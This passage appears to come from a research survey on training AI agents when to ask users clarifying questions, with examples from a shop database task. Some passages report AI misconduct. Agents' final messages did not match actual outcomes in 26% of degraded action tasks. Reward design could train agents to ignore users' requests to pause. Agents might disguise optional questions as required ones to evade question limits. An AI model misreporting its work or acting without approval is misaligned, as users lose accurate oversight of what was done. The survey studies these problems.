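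They also tried rewarding the agent for writing an accurate note about what it knew and what was missing. Within a group of rollouts, the accuracy of the notes barely correlated with success (−0.07 to +0.04). Adding this accuracy score to the reward changed whether a rollout was credited or blamed in 13 to 17% of cases. Over 60 training steps, the agent earned 6.6 points less task reward than one trained without the score. Its notes became better formatted but not much more accurate, and the share of missing details it listed correctly fell from 7% to 5%.

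STAGPO uses the same notes, but only to match situations, so a wrong note does little harm if several rollouts make the same mistake. The researchers confirmed that the improvement came from the matching by testing an agent that wrote the notes but received ordinary GRPO credit. It completed 60.1% of the tasks.

*C3* (Jian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that use tools. A successful rollout can include bad steps, and training on the final score reinforces them. Rewarding or penalising those steps directly did not consistently help. Leaving the reward unchanged and reducing the bad steps' credit after GRPO or a similar method had calculated it improved results across several benchmarks. Adding a bonus for questions changes the agent's goal, whereas STAGPO and *C3* change only how credit is assigned to steps.

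### When the final score may be enough

*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that final scores alone can train small models on long tasks, and that researchers turned to step-by-step rewards because they ran too few rollouts. If each rollout succeeds with probability *p* and a group has *n* rollouts, the chance that the group contains both successes and failures, which GRPO needs in order to learn anything, is

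1 − *p*^*n* − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a hard task with a 5% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 34% with eight rollouts and 81% with 32. Small groups also give uneven credit. If one rollout in eight succeeds, each of its steps gets a credit of +2.65, whether or not the step helped, while each step in the failed rollouts gets −0.38.

With larger groups and a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved by more than 50 points on AppWorld, a test of everyday tasks in simulated apps. It reached the top of the public leaderboard in February 2026. The same approach improved a smaller model by 16.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. This is good evidence that long tasks don't always need credit for individual steps.

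Neither benchmark has a user who can answer, so the result doesn't extend directly to clarifying questions. Larger groups on these benchmarks would only reinforce guessing more reliably. With a user in the episode, larger groups would help an agent discover rare questions, but slowly. If an agent asks a useful question in one rollout out of a hundred, each request would need about 160 rollouts for 80% of groups to contain such a question. Adding questions to the example transcripts first, as Cook and colleagues did, takes much less compute.

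Once the agent does ask, a shared final score can work well if the episode consists mostly of questions. It worked well for the assistant that Pranav and colleagues trained with 32 rollouts per request. Li and colleagues used groups of five rollouts and Bao and colleagues used groups of eight, and plain GRPO has the most trouble with hard tasks when groups are that small. Their gains over plain GRPO might shrink with 32 rollouts, but neither study tested that. Developers have the strongest reason to credit questions separately when they have few rollouts per task or are training a coding agent that asks one question in fifty steps.

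## Preventing unnecessary questions and confirmations

An agent rewarded for useful questions also needs a penalty for asking, so that it leaves out useless ones. In the rule that the agent should ask when *a*(*s* − *p*) > *c*, the penalty is *c*, the score lost by asking. Suppose, as before, that the agent guesses the right date for the shop's filter two times in three, that an answer makes success certain, and that the user always replies. The answer is then worth a third of a completed task, so the agent should ask only if *c* is less than that.

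| Cost of a question, *c* | Average score for asking | Average score for guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.67 | Ask |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.67 | Ask |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Equal |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 | Guess |

The shop and the request are the same in every row. An employee who dislikes being asked a question 0.4 times as much as she values the finished filter is better off with an agent that guesses, even though a third of its filters will use the wrong date.

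The right value of *c* is hard to find because it varies with the person and the moment. An employee at her desk can answer in ten seconds. If she is in a meeting, the agent may wait an hour, and the delay may matter more than the interruption. The harm of a wrong guess also varies. In the table, a wrong filter scores 0, the same as no filter, but a wrong total in a tax return is worse than no total. If a wrong filter does as much harm as a right one does good, guessing earns only 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average, and the agent should ask even when *c* is 0.40. A trainer usually picks one number for all these cases before training starts.

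### The same charge for every question

The simplest method subtracts a fixed penalty from the score for each question. This works if the agent can already tell useful questions from useless ones. Suppose it can't, and only one in ten of its questions is about something useful, like the date. That question adds a third of a task's score and the other nine add nothing, so the average gain is 0.033 per question. With a penalty of 0.05, asking lowers the score overall, so training makes all questions rarer, including the one about the date. An agent that has not yet learned to use answers well has the same problem, because the penalty applies before its questions start to raise the score.

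The clearest demonstration involves searches rather than questions to a user. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer factual questions with a search tool. When only the final answer earned reward, the agent searched in nearly every run by training step 50, and by the end about half of its searches came after it already had enough evidence. With a fixed penalty for searching, the agent searched much less, but its accuracy fell below the unpenalized agent's and training collapsed at around step 250.

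A fixed penalty also becomes outdated during training. In the same study, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, so a search that was necessary early in training could be unnecessary later.

Tang and colleagues therefore ran each question with and without the search tool. If enough runs succeeded without the tool, they penalised every search. If runs succeeded only with it, they penalised only searches beyond the fewest used in any successful run. If the comparison was unclear, they penalised none. The penalty began only after accuracy had stopped improving and applied only to fully correct answers, so a failed run received no extra penalty however often it had searched. Averaged over seven sets of questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 48.7% accuracy with 0.97 searches per question. HiPRAG,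 a rival method that penalises unnecessary search steps, reached 49.8% with 2.19.

For the date filter, a trainer could run the agent with and without a simulated user. The trainer would penalize a question about the date if the agent usually found the heading "Payments received" on its own, but not if it succeeded only with the user's help. But a person's time is more valuable than a search engine's, so removing the penalty for every necessary question may be too generous.

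### A limit on the number of questions

Limiting the number of questions avoids having to choose a penalty for each one. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) gave agents an interruption budget, a maximum number of questions per task. Once an agent reached the maximum, the system refused further questions and the agent continued without them. The researchers tested eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks, with simulated users who began with a general goal and gave details only when asked. Without a limit, the agents asked 2.84 questions per session and earned 49.4 points out of 100.

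| Questions allowed | Points lost | Cost to the user's attention saved | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 2.8 | 36% | 80% |

The paper's abstract emphasises that agents with a question budget kept 86 to 94% of their reward. That figure understates the effect of the budget, because agents that could not ask any questions already earned about 35 points. The last column of the table is the fairer measure, and it shows that a limit of one question halved the gain from asking.

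The cost to the user's attention is more than a count of questions. A language model rates how easy each question is to read, *r*, from 0 to 20, and how valuable the answer is likely to be, *v*, from 0 to 10. A question has high value only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task needs it and the user knows it. The cost of one question is

1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10)

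and therefore lies between 1 and 3. In an invented example, "Order date or payment date?" might get 19 for readability and 9 for value, which makes its cost 1.15. "Which file draws the report?" is just as readable, but its value might be 1, for a cost of about 1.95.

Zhang and colleagues checked this formula against human judgement. Two professional annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations without knowing the costs. In the 60 pairs where both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators found the one with the higher cost more tiring 75% of the time, leaving out ties. The rating of value alone matched their judgement 73.6% of the time, while the number of words in the questions did little better than chance, at 56.7%. This suggests that people mind pointless questions more than long ones. In the other 60 pairs, the conversation with more questions was the more tiring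 one only 62.5% of the time. However, the annotators were only reading simulated conversations, and people who have to answer the questions while working may feel differently.

The study's results also let a developer decide whether to limit questions without knowing the exact value of *c*. Questions beyond the third earned only 1.8 points of reward per unit of user attention, about half the overall average of 3.5. A limit of three is therefore better for users who would give up more than about two points to save one unit, and no limit is better for users who would give up less. The developer only needs to know which group the users are in.

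The best limit on questions varies by model. On telecom support tasks without a limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points over not asking, whereas OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. With a unit of attention valued at three points, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one. Prompting a model to ask sparingly was no substitute for a limit, since it reduced the attention used by only 16%.

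A limit does not determine which questions the model should ask. The researchers had the model review each question before sending it, using a stored record of everything the user had said. This reduced the demand on the user's attention by a further 13% with little loss of reward. Without the record, the review lowered reward for the same demand on attention, probably because the model could not see that the user had already answered.

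The review also blocked some useful questions. In the shopping tasks, the user had an average of 7.1 unstated requirements, and the agents uncovered only 31% of them even without a limit on asking. Reviewing made this slightly worse, because the model mistook options listed on a product page for the shopper's preferences. The bigger problem in these tasks was that agents asked too little, which a budget can't fix. Budgets also count messages, so an agent can pack several questions into one, although the readability score should penalize this.

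### Estimating the value of a question

An agent can also estimate, before it asks, whether an answer would be worth the interruption. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, describe a method called REVOIR that needs no training. The language model lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It imagines the user's reply to a possible question under each meaning, updates the weights, and estimates how good its work would be afterwards. It then compares two values:

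- value of asking = expected result after the answer − cost of reading the question − cost of answering it
- value of acting = expected result of acting now

The agent asks only if the first is larger. For the date filter, the model might give the payment date a weight of 2/3 and the order date 1/3, which gives the same comparison as the table at the start.

The method also allows for users who correct mistakes. Suppose the employee notices a wrong filter and corrects it, the agent then gets it right, and each correction lowers the score by *k*. Acting without asking scores 1 − *k*/3 on average, because only a third of guesses need correcting. Asking scores 1 − *c*, so it is better only if *c* is less than *k*/3. If a question lowers the score by 0.05 and a correction by 0.10, the agent should guess, since acting scores 0.97 and asking 0.95. If the correction means refiling a tax return,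 *k* is much higher and the agent should ask.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on ambiguous factual questions. When simulated users could correct answers, REVOIR was the only method that reduced the total number of questions and corrections. In a second test, an agent planned cooking tasks for a simulated person with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences when its prompt included examples of other people's preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Giving a model more time to reason did not have this effect. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at its higher reasoning settings, and its answers improved only slightly and irregularly.

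The estimate is only as good as the model's list of possible meanings. If the list omits the possibility that the report might have to leave out refunds, the model will assign no value to asking about them. The method also looks only one question ahead, so it undervalues a question that mainly helps reveal what to ask next. Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler gate that compared a question's estimated information gain with a fixed threshold. The gate did not lower the attention cost, and in a follow-up with three GPT models under the same budget, it earned 4.6 fewer points than the budget alone at equal cost.

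A trainer can measure the value of a question instead of relying on the model to estimate it. In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) run copies of an unfinished conversation forward. In some runs the agent first asks a chosen question, and in others it continues without asking it but may still ask something later. The question's value is the difference between the average scores of the two sets of runs. A small extra model, the controller, learns to predict this difference. After training, the agent asks the question the controller rates highest, but only if its predicted value is above zero.

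In the shop, suppose three runs without the date question score 1, 1 and 0, and three runs with it all succeed but each lose 0.05 for asking. The average scores are 0.67 and 0.95, so the question is worth 0.95 − 0.67 = 0.28. Later in training, the agent may have learned to look for the heading "Payments received" and succeed every time without asking. The question is then worth −0.05, and the controller should learn to stop asking it. This is why the researchers collect new pairs of runs throughout training. In all six of their comparisons, a controller that kept learning did better on average than one they had frozen.

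With Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten tests, beating the best alternative by up to 13.2 points. A fixed threshold for asking can transfer poorly between tasks. One alternative, which asks when a measure passes a threshold, raised the untrained model's score on travel planning from 26.7 to 46.2%, but lowered it on another task in the same collection from 49.1 to 20.3%. CLEAT's scores include a penalty for questions only where a benchmark specifies one, so elsewhere the method would remove questions that make the result worse, but not those that only waste the user's time. It also needs an environment that can restart from the middle of a task, which is easier with a simulated user than with a real one.

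### One person and several agents

Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what else is waiting for the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) mathematically models one person overseeing several agents, each of which lacks one piece of information. In each period, an agent can search the records for that information or do work that doesn't depend on it, and can also send the person a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model separately penalizes delay, searching, notifying the person and the person's effort in answering.

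Because of this separation, letting an agent withdraw a question can make it better to ask sooner. Suppose an agent has one period of other work to do, the person is available half the time, and a search finds the answer half the time. A period of delay, a notification and an answer each carry a penalty of 1, and a search carries a penalty of 0.1. If the agent has to stop searching once it has asked, its best plan is to search first and ask only if that fails. If it can withdraw the question, it should ask immediately. When the person is available, the answer arrives while the agent does its other work. Otherwise, the agent searches and withdraws the question if it finds the answer.

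| Average per task | Cannot withdraw, searches first | Can withdraw, asks first |
|---|---|---|
| Periods until the task is done | 2.50 | 1.75 |
| Searches | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Notifications sent | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Questions the person answers | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Total cost | 3.60 | 3.55 |

Withdrawal lowers the total cost even though the person answers 50% more questions, because the benefit of faster work slightly outweighs the extra demand on them. This result depends on the costs assumed. If each notification cost 1.2, searching first would have the lower total cost, at 3.70 against 3.75. Across the wider range of settings that Wang and colleagues examined, withdrawal always lowered the cost, and it increased the number of answers in 19 to 40% of cases. They conclude that people shouldn't judge agents only by how rarely they ask.

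When several agents need answers from the same person, answering one makes the others wait. If two agents are stuck and the person is available half the time, the agent answered second waits two extra periods on average. In one of the paper's examples, adding a third task reverses which of two questions the person should answer first, even though those two haven't changed, so no fixed score for each question can always produce the best order. The paper's policy instead estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 invented cases, its plans were on average 0.07% worse than the best possible plan and 18 to 31% better than three common rules for when to ask.

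The model assumes that the person's answers are always right and that the agent knows how likely a search is to succeed, which is rarely true in real projects.

### Asking early enough

An agent with other work to do can ask early and continue while it waits. If it delays the question too long, the answer is worth less because the agent may have already built on a wrong assumption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* puts a limit on the answer's value: if a share *C* of the agent's actions so far depended on the missing information, the answer is worth at most 1 − *C* times its value at the start. For example, if 60% of the agent's work on the filter already relies on the order date, an answer that was worth a third of a task at the start is now worth at most 0.13. That still justifies a penalty of 0.05 for asking, but not one of 0.20.

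To measure the effect, the researchers prevented the agents from asking questions and inserted the missing information themselves at a chosen point in the task. They tested four models on 84 incomplete requests. The figures below are for tasks that needed several outside tools, and show the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | Never supplied | After 10% of the work | After 30% | After 50% | After 70% | After 90% | In the request from the start |
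|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| An input, such as which data to use | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

Information about the goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through a task. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point came after the first or second action. Information about inputs was less valuable to begin with and lost value more gradually, perhaps because agents can find some of it by exploring.

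The paper's results are more mixed than its abstract, which claims that information arriving after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than none at all. Late information about the goal made almost no difference, and very late information about inputs did harm. But on coding tasks that lacked a constraint, the success rate was 0.68 when the agent received the constraint 90% of the way through, compared with 0.56 when it never did. Coding tasks may differ because an agent can rewrite code more easily than it can take back a sent message. Some groups were also small, with as few as five combinations of task and model.

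The researchers then let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of the sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Every request in the test was incomplete, so asking in about half the sessions is not obviously too much, although the paper calls GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier. The stronger finding is that the questions came late, when an answer about the goal had lost most of its value.

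However, the first message isn't always the best time to ask. In the database tests by Trinh and colleagues, agents discovered most gaps only after looking at the data. The shop's agent should probably ask after it has read the report's code and found the two date columns, but before it writes the filter.

### Requiring a question

If models ask too seldom or too late, a developer might require them to ask a question at the start of each task. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-6 Astra on web browser tasks. The agent had to find information in some tasks and do something, such as book a stay, in others. Each request used either its original wording or that of a simulated user, such as an older person who named no website. The score is the share of the task's requirements that the agent met.

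| Type of request | Score, asking optional | Score, question required | Steps, asking optional | Steps, question required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information, original wording | 0.762 | 0.776 | 41.1 | 49.1 |
| Information, simulated person's wording | 0.582 | 0.549 | 37.0 | 50.0 |
| Action, original wording | 0.583 | 0.472 | 17.0 | 25.7 |
| Action, simulated person's wording | 0.278 | 0.285 | 18.8 | 24.5 |

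The requirement added 6 to 13 steps and did not clearly improve any score. The largest change was a drop of 0.111 on the action tasks in their original wording. There were only 36 of these tasks; five went from success to failure and one from failure to success. The 95% interval for the drop runs from exactly zero to 0.250.

In those five, the simulated user answered the compulsory question with a condition that was not in the task, such as a year for which the website had no matching data, or a wish to confirm by message before hiring someone. The agent followed the condition and did not submit anything. The simulated user therefore caused part of the drop. In the main experiment, where asking was optional, 78% of the simulated user's answers added details that were not in the task. But real people also add wishes when asked, and an agent that follows them has served the user well even if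 the checker marks the task as failed.

Across the nine models in the main experiment, only 24% of 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already said, and the rest were unrelated to the requirements. Of the cases where a simulated person's wording led to a lower score than the original, only 17% lost points solely on requirements the person had never mentioned. In 60%, the agent worked on a requirement the person did mention but got it wrong, and a clarifying question would not have prevented most of those errors.

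### Approval before an irreversible step

As the customer's lost "yes" showed, the rule gives no value to asking for confirmation when the user is sure to approve. But the shop's employee is entitled to decide whether her shop should stop taking orders for a few minutes while the agent builds an index on the live database, even if the agent knows she would agree.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that take the initiative, therefore treats permission as a fixed constraint. The agent keeps a record of what the user has authorised, for what purpose and until when. Only verified consent can change this record, not the agent's belief that the user would probably agree. The agent first rules out every action that lacks permission, then weighs the burden of interrupting and asking among the actions that remain, so no value of *c* can justify an unapproved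 payment.

Limits on questions should also separate required questions from optional ones. Zhang and colleagues did not count identity checks, or confirmations that the shop's policy required, against an agent's limit. Otherwise an agent might use its last question to ask about a product's colour and have none left to ask for approval of the purchase. Because an agent could avoid the limit by presenting an ordinary question as a required one, they used a language model to sort the messages. It agreed with human labels 91% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. Any message that added an optional question to a required one counted against the limit.

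Scoring can also penalize an agent for pausing when the user wanted it to. In the tests by Li and colleagues, some simulated users asked for a draft or wanted to review the result before the agent sent anything. The agents asked a question in 78% of the action tasks where the user wanted such a review, compared with 16% where the user just wanted the action done. But the checker tested only whether the action was completed. Of the 343 action tasks that scored lower than they had with the original request, the agent had correctly stopped in 138. A completion reward based on that checker would train an agent to ignore requests to wait.

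Asking for approval constantly creates a different risk, because people may stop reading what they approve. As an invented example, suppose that one planned action in a hundred is wrong, that a wrong action does damage worth 100 completed tasks, and that reading a request takes effort worth 0.05 tasks. If the user reads carefully enough to catch nine mistakes in ten, each request prevents damage worth 0.9 tasks on average, so it is well worth making. If twenty trivial requests a day have taught the user to click "yes", and they catch only one mistake in thirty, the same request prevents damage worth only 0.03 tasks, which is less than the effort of reading it. In this example, trivial requests do harm mainly by making the user less likely to catch mistakes in important ones.

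A brief search found no field study of how often people approve an agent's requests without reading them. Zhang and colleagues provide only indirect evidence, because they show that avoidable questions make a conversation more tiring for people, but not that tired people approve the wrong thing. Simulated users can't provide the missing evidence because a language model playing the user reads every request in full, however many there are. An agent trained with one therefore never learns that requests become less effective when they are frequent. A company could measure this effect by occasionally inserting a harmless but plainly wrong request into a test group's work and counting how many people approve it.

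### Fewer interruptions or a pause before acting

One reason for agents to interrupt users less is that three quarters of their questions in the browser tests were not about anything the user had left out. Even good questions have diminishing returns, as the budgets showed. When a mistake is easy to fix, it can be better for the agent to act and let the user correct it, since only wrong guesses then take up the user's time. And if people do stop reading requests that come too often, an agent that seldom interrupts makes them more likely to read the few approval requests that matter.

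Agents have good reason to pause before actions that a correction can't undo, such as sending a message or making a payment. For these, *k* in the earlier comparison is very large, so even a small chance of error justifies the wait. The user also has a right to decide, however accurate the agent is.

The budgets in *Ask Less, Ask Better* don't restrict required confirmations, and nobody proposes that the agent pause before opening a file. The two positions disagree only about the actions in between, where the user could undo a mistake once they notice it. Acting first therefore depends on the agent reporting honestly what it did, and Li and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that it will. In 26% of the action tasks that scored lower than with the original request, the agent's final message did not match the outcome. The rate ranged from 6% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 39% for DeepSeek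 V4.1 Flash, so a user can safely let Claude act and report more often than DeepSeek.

Adding the shop's database index is one of these in-between cases. The employee can remove the index later, but she can't recover the orders customers abandoned while it was being built. She could avoid repeated questions by allowing the agent to add indexes after closing time until the end of the month. The agent would record that permission and its limits, add indexes at night without asking, and still need her approval to add one at noon.
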